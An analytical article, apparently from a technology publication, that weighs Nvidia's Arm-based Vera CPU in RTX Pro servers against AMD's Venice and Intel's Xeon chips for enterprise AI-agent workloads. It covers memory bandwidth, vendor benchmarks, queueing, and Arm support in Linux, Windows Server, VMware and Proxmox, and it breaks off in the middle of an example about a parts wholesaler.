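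Manufacturers normally solder this kind of memory in place because it needs very short wires to run at full speed. Vera's replaceable SOCAMM modules sit close enough to the CPU that they don't need soldering, but they are a special part, and a company can't use its existing DDR5 modules in a Vera server. A server with two Vera CPUs also holds at most 3 terabytes, whereas the DDR5 slots in Giga Computing's Intel version would hold 4 terabytes with 128-gigabyte modules. Vera does support CXL, a standard for attaching more memory through the server's PCIe connections.

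XPU.pub judges that the memory makes Vera less suitable for servers that enterprises run on their own premises. This is a serious drawback because Nvidia designed the RTX Pro line for those enterprises. Vera's advantage in bandwidth per watt may not last, since AMD plans to release Verano, a server CPU that supports the same kind of memory, in 2027.

### The link between the two CPUs

In a server with two CPUs, each has its own memory, and a program running on one often needs data held by the other. Vera chips exchange data over NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's own connection between neighboring chips. Nvidia advertises 1.8 terabytes per second in both directions combined, so each CPU can read the other's memory at up to 900 gigabytes per second, about three quarters of the rate at which it reads its own. The link also keeps the two chips' caches consistent, so programs do not have to copy data back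 and forth. Reaching the other chip's memory still takes longer than reaching local memory, so the operating system treats the memory as two zones.

Nvidia designed NVLink-C2C mainly to connect Vera to the GPUs in the NVL72, and XPU.pub says Vera has large memory and fabric bandwidth so that it can feed them data. The RTX Pro 6000 uses PCIe instead. Even with the latest version of PCIe that Vera supports, sixteen lanes carry at most 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, about a seventh of what NVLink-C2C can carry. A Vera RTX Pro server therefore has the fast link between its CPUs but not between CPU and GPU, where an x86 CPU with the same generation of PCIe can match Vera's bandwidth.

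### One supplier for the main chips

When an x86 RTX Pro server crashes after a software update, the customer may need answers from Nvidia, from Intel or AMD, and from the server's manufacturer. With Vera, Nvidia is responsible for the CPU, the GPUs, the network chips and much of the AI software, and it can test them together before they reach customers. Nvidia says it developed the Olympus core alongside its GPUs, networking, storage and software to improve the whole system, not just the CPU.

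Confidential computing is the best example of what this can achieve. The hardware encrypts data even while programs are using it, so other users of the machine or a dishonest administrator can't read it. At Hot Chips, Nvidia said it had to design the CPU, GPU and network card together to do this across a whole rack. For instance, the GPU checks the requests it receives from the CPU. Nvidia has described the complete version for the NVL72, but an air-cooled server with PCIe cards may not offer all of it.

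Nvidia also publishes a reference architecture, a blueprint that combines Vera with Vera Rubin systems and OpenShell. Following it could save a company without AI hardware specialists a good deal of time. Carter liked that Nvidia had limited itself to particular jobs, and thought the industry's earlier attempts to sell Arm servers had failed partly because they targeted the whole market.

However, Nvidia hasn't shown that good integration requires its own CPU. The x86 RTX Pro servers also follow Nvidia's specification, and the company still supports Intel hosts for its newest GPUs. Roach reported in October that Oracle was planning clusters that combine Rubin GPUs with pairs of Xeon 6 CPUs. A customer who buys everything from Nvidia also loses some bargaining power on price, because it has no second CPU supplier.

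Nvidia itself benefits from designing its own core. ServeTheHome explains that a company pays Arm much lower royalties for a core it designs than for one of Arm's. The custom core also gives Nvidia a product that no other CPU maker sells.

Nvidia also promotes Vera on availability. Agents have increased demand for CPUs, and a buyer who can't get enough x86 chips might accept the trouble of moving to Arm. Marriott, the Nvidia vice president, told Burke in June that Vera was in full production, with no memory shortage in sight that would slow it. But Marriott also called demand for CPUs the biggest short-term risk and, when asked whether a customer could buy 1,000 Vera chips on any given day, replied, "We hope that to be the case."

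In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Nvidia presented the agreements as support for AI infrastructure in general, so they don't guarantee substrates for Vera. Enterprises will also compete with much larger customers for Vera chips.

### Who has tested or bought Vera

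Oracle is the largest of these customers with a known plan. According to a daily.dev summary of an Nvidia blog post, Oracle intends to install hundreds of thousands of Vera CPUs, starting in 2026. Its cloud customers have been able to rent them since 27 October, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reported. OpenAI, which trained GPT-6 Astra on an Oracle cluster with more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, is also bringing Vera into production.

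Amazon's cloud division is also working to add Vera, which it announced along with plans for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, according to Nvidia. All three companies depend on Nvidia for GPUs and have reasons to stay on good terms with it. Their orders are good evidence that Vera works at scale but weaker evidence that it beats x86, because Nvidia's CPU may have been one item in a much bigger deal.

24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026) reported that the German climate computing center DKRZ has also chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. Climate models need a lot of memory bandwidth, which is one of Vera's strengths, but they have little in common with office agents.

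Redpanda, which makes software for moving streams of data between programs, published some of the first outside tests. Nvidia had given it early access to the chip, so ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* calls the results only "third-party (ish)". Redpanda compared Vera with AMD's Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids and found it well ahead in database queries and in the slowest response times, which matter most to Nvidia's argument. It also measured how much data cores could pass to one another. Vera was behind with only a few cores but far ahead by 64. This is roughly what one would expect from the two designs, since only a small group of cores can stay on one chiplet.

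In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Coutand (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, ran agents' coding tasks 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on "traditional CPUs" and plans to use Vera in a coming production system. Nvidia is an investor in Perplexity, having joined its January 2024 funding round. Coutand describes Perplexity and the other early users as partners and gives results from five of the others.

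| Early user | Business | Result on Vera |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | Runs AI models for other companies | Up to 2.2 times the speed of the best x86 CPU at coordinating agents |
| Modal | Rents out computing for AI, including sandboxes | Up to twice the sandbox work per core |
| Daytona | Provides sandboxes for agents | 1,000 sandboxes started in 10.8 seconds, compared with 88.4 on x86 |
| ClickHouse | Makes a database for analytics | Speed rose almost in line with the number of cores, up to 176 |
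| DuckLabs | Develops the DuckDB database | About 1.5 times the median performance of an Intel Xeon 6 system |

Modal and ClickHouse provide the most direct support for Nvidia's argument. The advantage Modal measured grew under heavy load, and ClickHouse found little slowdown as it used more cores. Daytona's result is harder to interpret. Its sandboxes started about eight times as fast on Vera, a far larger gain than Nvidia claims for its cores, so some other difference between the two systems probably contributed. Nvidia also chose which results to publish, and partners with disappointing results had little reason to offer them.

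Nvidia runs some of its own chip-design software on Vera and reports that verification and simulation work ran up to 1.5 times as fast in early tests. Cadence and Synopsys, which make such software, are adapting their programs for the chip. Those adaptations may be more useful to outside companies than the speed figure, because these companies depend on vendors for Arm versions of commercial programs.

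Most of the early testers don't have that problem. Redpanda, ClickHouse and DuckLabs write the software they tested, so they can produce an Arm version themselves. ClickHouse used its standard Arm release, without adjusting it for Vera. A retailer or an insurer that has bought its programs from dozens of vendors over twenty years usually can't produce Arm versions itself, and Nvidia has not yet published results from such a company.

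## AMD's and Intel's case for staying with x86

The retailers and insurers that can't recompile their programs for Arm already run them on servers with Intel or AMD CPUs. Both chipmakers agree with Nvidia that agents make the CPU more important, but disagree with it about which CPU to buy. AMD argues that agents create several kinds of CPU work and that no single chip suits them all. Intel argues that queues delay a busy server more than slow cores do.

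### Agents and ordinary business software

AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a longer chain of work than Nvidia's typical agent task, which is a short script in a sandbox. A web server accepts the user's request, and a control program gathers the background the model needs. A search program looks for relevant documents, the agent queries company databases and runs short-lived tools, and another program checks the result before the web server sends the answer back. AMD assigns the large model's reasoning to GPUs and the rest to the CPU.

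Most of this is ordinary server work. Databases, web servers and caches (programs that keep often-used data in memory) handle thousands of small, mostly independent requests, which can be spread across many cores. A CPU with twice as many cores can serve up to twice as many requests, provided the memory and network keep up. A very fast core helps less, because no single request takes long.

AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) divides the CPU's work in agentic AI into three jobs. The first is running the agents' sandboxes, which requires many cores. The second is hosting the GPUs, which requires a high clock rate and fast connections. The third is running the databases and business applications that agents use. AMD offers different chips for these jobs and argues that "optimizing one generic CPU for all of them means compromising on each". It is presumably referring to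 CPUs like Vera, which comes in a single 88-core version.

AMD's chips all run x86 programs, so a company can move a program from one to another without recompiling it. Intel (2026) also cites the large stock of x86 software as a reason to choose its CPUs for AI servers. Suppose an insurer's AI agents depend on a claims system that its vendor sells only for x86. On an x86 RTX Pro server, the insurer can run the claims system, the agents' tools and the GPU software together, and its staff already know how to manage them.

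The insurer could also leave the claims system on an older x86 server and let agents on a Vera machine query it over the network. This option is the main weakness in AMD's argument about Vera RTX Pro servers. Many enterprises keep their large databases and web servers on machines without GPUs, so those programs may never run on a GPU server's CPU. AMD's case is stronger for a company that wants one machine to do everything. But that company can't use three specialized chips either, and has to choose one CPU model to both host the GPUs and run the sandboxes.

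### The Venice chips

AMD launched its new server CPU, EPYC Venice, in July 2026. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores and 512 threads, compared with 192 cores in the largest Turin chip. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) gives it a list price of $14,904, or $58 per core. The 192-core Turin chip costs $62 per core, and Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P costs $109 per core.

The 256 cores use a compact version of AMD's new Zen 6 design and run at up to 4.1 gigahertz. A 96-core model, the EPYC 9686F, reaches 5 gigahertz and is AMD's choice for hosting GPUs. It is rated at 500 watts, slightly above Vera's maximum of 450. AMD has added a feature that keeps chosen cores at a high clock rate while the others run background work more slowly. That could suit a server where a few cores feed the GPUs and the rest run agents' scripts.

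Venice also has 128 lanes of PCIe 6, which carries twice as much data per lane as PCIe 5. StorageReview calls it the first server CPU with PCIe 6, but Vera also has PCIe 6, and Nvidia had delivered the first Vera chips in May. The extra speed means little for the RTX Pro 6000, because the card uses PCIe 5.

The large Venice chips fit the SP7 socket, which StorageReview describes as AMD's top tier, for cloud companies and supercomputers. Dell puts two of these chips in a 3U server. Enterprises are more likely to buy the smaller SP8 models, which AMD plans to release in the first half of 2027, as the Vera RTX Pro servers arrive. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* lists 21 SP8 models, from an 8-core chip rated at 130 watts to a 128-core chip rated at 400. One 16-core model reaches 5 gigahertz at 200 watts, which would suit a buyer who wants only a small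 host for a couple of GPUs.

AMD's closest equivalent to Vera is Verano, due in the second half of 2027. Ravi Kuppuswamy, who runs AMD's CPU engineering, has joked that it should be called "Vera-No". It has up to 72 cores, reaches 5 gigahertz and uses low-power LPDDR5X memory on replaceable modules, as Vera does. By adopting this type of memory, AMD concedes that Nvidia's choice was sensible for this job. Verano will come too late for the first buyers of Vera RTX Pro servers, and AMD intends it mainly for rack-scale systems.

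AMD already had the SP7 chips in production in July and expected other manufacturers' servers to follow in the last quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gave the same quarter for the 256-core model. Nvidia announced its servers with a month left in that quarter, and there is no confirmation yet that customers have received Venice machines. Turin is therefore still the safer choice for a company that needs an AMD server now, although StorageReview reported that demand for the top models exceeded supply and waiting times had grown.

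### Memory bandwidth per core

Venice has 16 memory channels, each 8 bytes wide. With MRDIMMs, a faster type of DDR5 module, each channel makes 12.8 billion transfers per second:

16 × 8 × 12.8 billion ≈ 1.64 trillion bytes per second

AMD rounds this to 1.6 terabytes per second, a third more than Vera's 1.2. But the cores share this bandwidth, and the number of cores varies greatly between Venice models.

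- Vera, 88 cores: 1,200 ÷ 88 ≈ 13.6 gigabytes per second for each core
- Venice, 256 cores: 1,600 ÷ 256 ≈ 6.3 gigabytes per second for each core
- Venice, 96 cores: 1,600 ÷ 96 ≈ 16.7 gigabytes per second for each core

AMD's 256-core chip beats Vera on core count and total bandwidth, but each of its cores gets less than half as much bandwidth as a Vera core. Each core in AMD's 96-core chip gets about a fifth more bandwidth than a Vera core.

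The figures also assume MRDIMMs. Standard DDR5 modules in Venice run at 8 billion transfers per second, for a total memory bandwidth of about 1,024 gigabytes per second. The 96-core chip then has 10.7 gigabytes per second per core, less than Vera has.

The SP8 chips have only eight channels. With standard modules at the same speed, they would have 512 gigabytes per second, or 8 per core in a 64-core model and 4 per core in the 128-core model. A 32-core model would get 16 per core, so a buyer could match Vera's bandwidth per core, but only with far fewer cores. For enterprise servers, Nvidia's claim of more memory bandwidth will probably hold until Verano arrives.

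### AMD's tests against Xeon and Turin

AMD published tests of Venice in July, along with the raw scores. It chose the programs, the settings and the competing chips, ran the tests itself and didn't include Vera. The tests cover five parts of an agent's work:

- NGINX is a widely used web server. The score is the number of requests it answers per second.
- TPCx-AI runs complete machine-learning jobs, from preparing data to using the finished model. The score is the number of jobs per minute.
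- FAISS, a program from Meta, finds items similar to a given one, as an agent does when it looks for relevant documents.
- The database test combines MySQL, MongoDB and Redis, which many companies use.
- The agent replay repeats commands from recorded agent sessions.

For the replay, AMD gave tasks to an AI model and recorded every command the model issued. AMD then turned the commands into fixed scripts, so each CPU did the same work and no model was involved. The tasks were of five kinds: searching through code, compressing files, signing data, editing images and preparing documents for search. AMD ran all five at once and kept adding sessions until the chip could do no more work per second.

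| Test | Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | Turin, 192 cores | Venice, 256 cores | Venice relative to Xeon | Venice relative to Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | 10.2 million | 24.3 million | 28.8 million | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| TPCx-AI | 1,750 | 3,459 | 5,983 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| FAISS | 316,069 | 472,079 | 751,453 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Databases | 2.28 million | 3.87 million | 6.05 million | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Agent replay | 1.78 | 2.97 | 4.45 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

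Much of Venice's lead over the Xeon comes from having twice as many cores. In the agent replay, Venice did 2.5 times as much work as the Xeon, or 1.25 times as much per core. Venice has a third more cores than Turin and is rated at 600 watts instead of 500, but its NGINX score was only 18 percent higher. It therefore did less work per core than Turin and about the same amount per rated watt.

AMD also tested a 128-core version of Turin, which makes a fairer comparison with the 128-core Xeon. It beat the Xeon by 76 percent in NGINX, 30 percent in the agent replay and only 11 percent in the databases. An enterprise whose agents mostly query databases would therefore see little difference between Intel's and AMD's current chips at the same core count, even in tests AMD designed.

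AMD also tested the Xeon with standard memory at 6.4 billion transfers per second, although the chip can use MRDIMMs at 8.8 billion. Faster memory would probably not have closed the gap with the 256-core Venice. When AMD gave Venice 60 percent more memory bandwidth in scientific programs, one weather model ran 29 percent faster and a molecular simulation 11 percent faster. MRDIMMs would have given the Xeon 37.5 percent more bandwidth, and similar speedups would still leave it far behind.

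Small changes in the set-up can also affect the results. In a separate group of AMD tests that StorageReview reported, Venice handled 3.7 times as much NGINX traffic as the same Xeon model, compared with 2.8 times here.

All five scores measure how much work a full CPU completes per second, so they don't test Nvidia's main argument, which is about how long one agent waits for one script.

The same tests also suggest that Arm is no obstacle to good performance in common open-source programs, which weakens one possible argument for x86. AMD included Amazon's Graviton5, a 192-core Arm CPU, running in Amazon's cloud. It beat the Xeon in four of the five tests, and it beat the 128-core Turin in databases and the agent replay. In FAISS it reached only 38 percent of the Xeon's score, which reduced its average lead over the Xeon to 8 percent, from 41 percent without FAISS. The case for x86 therefore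 rests more on commercial software that companies can't recompile.

AMD has also tested CPUs as hosts for GPUs. In a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, a Turin host beat a Xeon 6960P by an average of 13 percent in the time to the first token of an answer. AMD projects that a Venice host would produce 1.8 times as many tokens per second as a Turin host, but only in an unusual setup where the model's weights stay in the CPU's memory and the server sends them to the GPU over PCIe while the model runs. The PCIe connection was already at 89 to 95 percent of its limit in that setup, so doubling its speed would nearly double the output. A model that fits in the GPU's own memory wouldn't gain this way.

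### Intel's argument about queues

Intel puts less emphasis on core counts. In an article on Intel's website, *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, Eibschitz Segal argues that customers should ask how many agents a rack can serve within an acceptable waiting time. The article cites an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CPU work and waiting took less than 1 percent of the total time when requests ran one at a time, and up to 15 percent when 32 ran at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queues, and Eibschitz Segal writes that a faster core cannot eliminate a queue.

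A simple model helps to test this. Let *s* be the number of jobs a core can finish per second and *a* the number that arrive. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length in the way that basic queueing theory assumes, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

1 ÷ (*s* − *a*) seconds

Suppose an ordinary core can finish ten jobs per second. The table compares it with a core 1.5 times as fast, roughly the advantage Nvidia reported over a 128-core Turin chip, and with two ordinary cores that share a queue. The two-core case needs a slightly longer formula. The job numbers are invented.

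| CPU | One job arrives per second | Nine jobs arrive per second |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary core | 111 milliseconds | 1,000 milliseconds |
| One core 1.5 times as fast | 71 milliseconds | 167 milliseconds |
| Two ordinary cores | 100 milliseconds | 125 milliseconds |

One fast core is clearly better than two ordinary cores when the server is quiet, because there is hardly any queue and a second core has little to do, but two ordinary cores are better when it is busy. Eibschitz Segal therefore has a point about busy servers, although a faster core still cuts the wait there by five sixths. Nvidia's and Intel's arguments apply to different loads, so a company would have to know how busy its server will be before choosing between them. The argument also helps AMD more than Intel, since AMD sells the chip with the most fast cores.

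Intel proposes measuring "delivered agents per rack", which is the number of agents a rack could serve in theory multiplied by three factors: how well the software distributes the work, how well the parts of the system are balanced, and how much routine work special circuits take over from the cores. If a rack could serve 1,000 agents in theory and the factors were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it would deliver 684.

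Xeon chips contain circuits for compressing and moving data, among other tasks. Intel says one of them made saving snapshots of a program's state about 1.2 times as fast. Intel can also combine ordinary DDR5 with memory attached over CXL. In a test with the software company SAP, this kept 96 percent of the performance and cut the cost of memory by about a quarter.

The measure is sensible, but it doesn't yet help a buyer compare Xeon with Vera. Eibschitz Segal promised that Intel would report agents per rack at a stated waiting time. In October, Intel repeated that performance should be measured this way, but its main figure for its new racks was "beyond 46,000 cores".

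### Intel's CPUs in 2026 and 2027

Those racks contain Xeon 6+, which Intel launched in June (Intel, 2026). It has up to 288 "efficiency" cores, which are smaller than the cores in Granite Rapids and use less power. Like AMD's 256-core chip, it suits work that divides easily into many small jobs. Even with 12 memory channels and modules running at 8 billion transfers per second, each core would get only about 2.7 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Intel offers the regular Xeon 6, which has fast cores, for GPU hosts.

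Intel is also adding support for faster memory. Tom's Hardware reported in July that some Xeon chips had gained support for standard modules at 8 billion transfers per second, and that Intel planned to support MRDIMMs at up to 8.8 billion in the first quarter of 2027. The Xeon 6980P already used MRDIMMs at that speed in a benchmark result published in June, so the planned change presumably extends support to other models. At 8.8 billion transfers per second, 12 channels provide 845 gigabytes per second, or 6.6 for each of the 6980P's 128 cores, which is about half of Vera's bandwidth per core.

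A bigger improvement should come with Xeon 7, code-named Diamond Rapids. It will have up to 256 fast cores and 1.28 gigabytes of shared cache, and Intel plans to release it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. In January, Intel told investors that it was focusing on a version with 16 memory channels. It also said that a later generation, Coral Rapids, would bring back multithreading, which implies that Diamond Rapids will run one thread per core. If so, it would have as many cores as Venice but half as many threads.

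Intel has said only that Xeon 7 will arrive in 2027, so the first Vera RTX Pro servers may well compete with Xeon 6 instead. Companies may also have trouble getting enough Xeon chips. Martin (2026) reported in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* that chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's "immediate priority" was to increase supply. The demand for Xeon chips shows that customers still want x86 servers.

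Intel also wants to replace the GPUs in these machines with its D-series card, which is air-cooled, fits a standard PCIe slot and has 480 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as the RTX Pro 6000. According to the comparison in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* (Martin, 2026), Intel's card is rated at 350 watts and Nvidia's at up to 600, but Intel's is slower, doing 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit calculations per second compared with Nvidia's 2 quadrillion.

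Both cards read their memory at roughly the same speed, which limits the benefit of Intel's extra capacity. At 1.5 terabytes per second, Intel's card needs about a third of a second to read all 480 gigabytes. A model that filled the card and used all its weights for every token would produce only about three tokens per second for one user. Models that use a small part of their weights for each token would run much faster. In October, Intel was still supplying samples to customers, so the D-series is a plan for an all-Intel server rather than a current alternative to Nvidia's.

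### Intel as Nvidia's partner

Intel's best evidence that x86 still belongs in AI servers is that Nvidia uses Xeons in its own systems. In March 2026, Nvidia chose Xeon 6 as the host CPU for the DGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight of its newest GPUs. The previous model, the DGX B300, also uses a Xeon. Nvidia would be unlikely to sell these systems with Intel's chips if its GPUs needed Vera to perform well. Oracle also plans to build Rubin clusters with pairs of Xeon 6 CPUs.

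Nvidia is keeping x86 for customers who want it while it builds up its own alternative, so its use of Xeon doesn't mean it prefers Intel's chip. CRN's *Nvidia To Use Intel Xeon 6 CPUs For DGX Rubin NVL8 Systems* (2026) noted that the company was making a bigger push with Vera at the same time. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Supports Intel Xeon 6 as Host CPU Option* (2026) reported that Nvidia also offers Vera with the HGX version of the NVL8.

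Nvidia and Intel went further in 2025, agreeing to develop several generations of data-center and PC products together. Nvidia backed the agreement with a $5 billion investment in Intel, which regulators have since cleared, according to TweakTown's *Intel CEO confirms ongoing collaboration with NVIDIA on new products*.

Intel is developing a custom data center Xeon that connects to Nvidia's GPUs over NVLink instead of PCIe. Tan told investors in January that the work was continuing, and TweakTown reports that both chief executives have confirmed the collaboration is active. Neither company appears to have given a launch date. The PC chip, which combines Intel's CPU cores with Nvidia graphics, is further off than the 2025 announcement may have suggested. *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028* (Liang, 2026) reported that Intel had scheduled it for the first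 quarter of 2028.

The custom Xeon could get Intel into the large systems where Vera now has the advantage of a direct link to the GPUs. It would help Intel less in RTX Pro servers, whose GPUs use PCIe. Intel may therefore gain business from Nvidia in large AI systems while losing some to Vera in enterprise servers. AMD has no comparable agreement with Nvidia, and its Instinct GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's.

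## Resellers' doubts about moving enterprises to Arm

C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, an Ohio company that builds and sells Nvidia systems for enterprises, told Martin that the new servers could face hurdles because many customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86, the architecture Intel and AMD use. Howdyshell said enterprises set standards and keep to them until an alternative has been tried and tested.

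A standard in this sense might be one or two server models, one hypervisor (the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines) and a short list of operating systems. Staff then learn one set of tools and can restart almost any program on almost any machine. An Arm server does not fit several parts of such a standard.

Howdyshell said Vera would "probably" qualify as a tested standard in time, but called the change "a heavier lift initially". Performance, price-performance and availability could all win customers over, but Howdyshell suspects that the first buyers will be companies that want to be seen as early adopters, and most enterprises don't. Buyers can't yet judge price-performance or availability, because the servers have no public price and won't go on sale until 2027.

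This is one reseller's judgment. Advizex has little reason to criticize an Nvidia product, though it can sell a hesitant customer an x86 RTX Pro server instead. Techstrong.it's *VMware moves ESX toward Arm servers amid growing enterprise interest* likewise notes that enterprises have invested heavily in x86, and that moving a large set of virtual machines to another kind of CPU means retesting applications and replacing hardware. But the same article quotes Bernard Golden, a cloud computing expert, who thinks large customers want their own data centers to deliver the savings they have seen from Arm in the cloud.

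### HPE's case for a narrow target

The most developed answer to Howdyshell comes from John Carter, the HPE vice president who praised Nvidia for aiming Vera at particular jobs rather than the whole server market. Carter told Burke that an x86 CPU is like a two-lane highway, where raising the speed limit doesn't relieve a traffic jam, and that Vera adds lanes. He presumably meant paths to memory, not cores, since Vera has fewer cores than its rivals.

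HPE sells a Vera server, so Carter has a stake in its adoption. Carter also urged HPE's partners not to wait for the server to ship, saying it would then be too late to get ahead of demand. Howdyshell's customers, however, would rather other companies moved first.

Nvidia's own ambitions are wider than Carter's praise implies. In the same article, Chris Marriott of Nvidia said the company would have Arm products for every segment of the market by the end of 2026, from laptops to rack-scale systems, to "move the entire ecosystem". The two positions are compatible if Nvidia starts with AI and expects the rest of the market to follow. A programmer with an Arm laptop has good reason to make an Arm version of a program, which might then run on a Vera server too.

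### Linux and Kubernetes

The difficulty of moving to Arm depends on the software, and each layer needs an Arm version before anything above it can run. Linux is well supported. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies use, supports Nvidia's Grace from version 9.2 and in version 10. Setup was difficult at first because Grace needed a particular update to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a fresh installation of 9.2 took several workarounds.

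Red Hat (2026) publishes a separate edition for Nvidia's newer chips, Red Hat Enterprise Linux for Nvidia. According to Computer Weekly's *Red Hat capitalises on Nvidia for open source ‘rack-scale’ AI*, support for the Vera Rubin platform was to arrive with the hardware in the second half of 2026, and Red Hat moves improvements from the special edition into the ordinary one. That work continued during the year with Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:33486* (2026), a security update that also contains code that prepares for the performance counters of an Nvidia chip called T410, and fixes for Arm virtual machines.

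Vera Rubin pairs the Vera CPU with Rubin GPUs, while the new servers pair it with older Blackwell cards. Most of the work done for Vera Rubin should carry over, since the CPU is the same and Linux already has drivers for Blackwell on Arm. A careful buyer will still want Red Hat to certify the exact server model, which it can hardly do before manufacturers finish it.

Many companies run newer programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A container uses the host's kernel and contains compiled code, so it needs an Arm version to run on Vera. Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers across many machines, handles this fairly well. A developer can publish x86 and Arm versions under one name, and each machine downloads the one that fits. If only an x86 version exists, the container fails as soon as it starts on Vera, so administrators label the machines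 and tell Kubernetes which ones to avoid. Techzine's *Red Hat and Nvidia intensify AI collaboration for Rubin* reported that Red Hat planned to have OpenShift, its Kubernetes platform, ready for Rubin from the first day.

### Windows Server

Microsoft doesn't sell Windows Server for Arm. When Fulco (2026) asked about it in February in *Windows Server 2025 arm64*, a post on the company's forum, Microsoft's Artem Pronichkin answered that there were no plans for an Arm version and recommended Windows 11 instead. By May, Microsoft was evaluating support for more platforms, including Arm, but still had no plans, according to Pronichkin, who asked customers in a feedback session hosted by Pearl-Angeles (2026) what they would use it for. One customer replied that their organization had been looking at Arm in the cloud and on its own premises for containers, web servers and Active Directory, which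 manages user accounts.

Microsoft's Elden Christensen mentioned internal research on an Arm version of Windows Server as early as September 2024, in the forum thread *Windows Server on ARM64 (Insider Previews)*, opened by Steskalj (2023).

In November 2026, Microsoft released a public preview of Windows Server 2028. *Windows Server 2028 Preview* (Hartig, 2026) lists the eight changes that matter most to administrators. The list includes running AI models locally, with programs such as vLLM and Llama.cpp, but not an Arm version. Microsoft therefore wants Windows Server to be used for some of the same work that Nvidia is offering Vera for. An Arm version of Windows Server is very unlikely to be ready when the first Vera RTX Pro servers arrive in the first half of 2027.

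Nvidia's *Microsoft Windows Server Support* lists the RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition as a supported card, so the GPUs aren't the obstacle. A company that wants to use those cards under Windows Server has to buy the x86 machine.

### VMware and its rivals

Broadcom's VMware makes the leading software for running virtual machines on x86 servers. Its hypervisor, ESX, runs on Arm only as a technical preview, which Ling (2026) announced in May in *ESXi-Arm 9.1 Tech Preview Download Availability*. VMware's documentation limits the preview to a Supermicro server with Grace chips and to HPE and Gigabyte servers with CPUs from Ampere, another Arm chipmaker, so Vera isn't supported.

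The preview runs Arm versions of Red Hat, Ubuntu and SUSE Linux in virtual machines, but it lacks much of what large companies pay VMware for, including vSAN for shared storage, NSX for virtual networks and automatic protection against the loss of a host. Arm machines need a separate copy of VMware's management program, vCenter, which must run on an x86 host. Unsupported operations, such as moving a virtual machine from x86 to Arm, fail without an error message. Techstrong.it reported that VMware had given no date for a production release.

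Broadcom extended its Arm support in September. LeMagIT's *Explore 2026 : Broadcom confirme l'ouverture de VCF aux serveurs ARM* (2026) reported that VMware Cloud Foundation, the company's full suite, includes an engine for running AI agents on Arm servers, but the engine accepts only containers for now. In the May preview, VMware's Kubernetes service didn't work on Arm. The change helps a company that is starting an AI project, but not one that wants to move its existing virtual machines to Arm.

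Existing RTX Pro servers have a clear lead here. According to DataCentreNews UK, Nvidia and Broadcom have brought VMware Cloud Foundation to them. In August, Bhutani and Kurkure (2026) announced in *VMware Cloud Foundation Achieves NVIDIA Certification* that vSphere 9.1, the part of the suite that contains ESX, had passed Nvidia's tests at close to the speed of a server without a hypervisor. Those tests were presumably on x86, because VMware isn't in the Arm section of Nvidia's list of certified hypervisors from the same week. That section lists products from Rafay, Mirantis and OpenNebula, and only for the GB200 NVL, a rack-scale system with Grace CPUs. Nvidia hadn't yet certified any hypervisor for Vera.

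Proxmox, an Austrian company whose open-source hypervisor competes with VMware's, is further along with Arm. In August, Proxmox (2026) released its first officially supported Arm version, with support for Vera from the start. The company says this version has the same features as the x86 one, including clusters, shared storage and backups. It describes testing only on Grace Hopper systems, so its support for Vera is probably based more on the similarity of the two platforms than on long use.

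Proxmox makes moving to Arm a smaller step for a company that is already leaving VMware, perhaps because of Broadcom's price increases. A company staying with VMware would have to run a second hypervisor for one new server, which Howdyshell's standards are meant to prevent.

### Databases, security and backup

Popular open-source databases are no longer much of a problem. ClickHouse ran its ordinary Arm release on Vera, and AMD's tests included MySQL, MongoDB and Redis on an Amazon Arm chip. A database that runs on Windows Server has to stay on x86 because the operating system does. Microsoft also sells its SQL Server database for Linux, but it built that version for x86 at launch, so a customer should check the current requirements before planning a move.

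Security programs are harder to judge as a group. Many hook into the kernel to watch which files and network connections each program opens, so they must match both the instruction set and the kernel version. A vendor might support Arm on ordinary Red Hat Enterprise Linux but not on the edition for Nvidia's newest chips. One missing security program can stop a purchase, because many companies don't allow unmonitored servers on their networks.

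Backup depends on the hypervisor. Some products copy a virtual machine's whole disk from outside, so the disk's contents matter little. On a server that runs Linux directly, the backup product usually needs a small program installed on the machine, and that program must have an Arm version. The buyer has to ask each vendor whether it supports the exact version of Linux on Arm.

### Nvidia's own software

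Nvidia has had the longest time to prepare. Its AI libraries already run on Arm in every system that uses Grace as the host CPU. Its graphics software seems less proven on Arm. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro cards partly for simulation and design, and its main platform for this, Omniverse, runs on Arm Linux. However, Nvidia's *Technical Requirements* tells Arm users to install one of two recent driver versions, or a newer one, because earlier ones crashed in parts of the 3D software. Most Grace systems are used for AI or scientific computing, so fewer customers have probably had the chance to find such faults.

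### One Vera server among twenty x86 hosts

Suppose a wholesaler of machine parts runs 300 virtual machines under VMware on 20 x86 servers. About half of the virtual machines use Windows Server. The company buys one Vera RTX Pro server for an agent that answers questions about orders and stock. VMware's preview doesn't cover Vera, so the staff install Red Hat Enterprise Linux directly on the new server.

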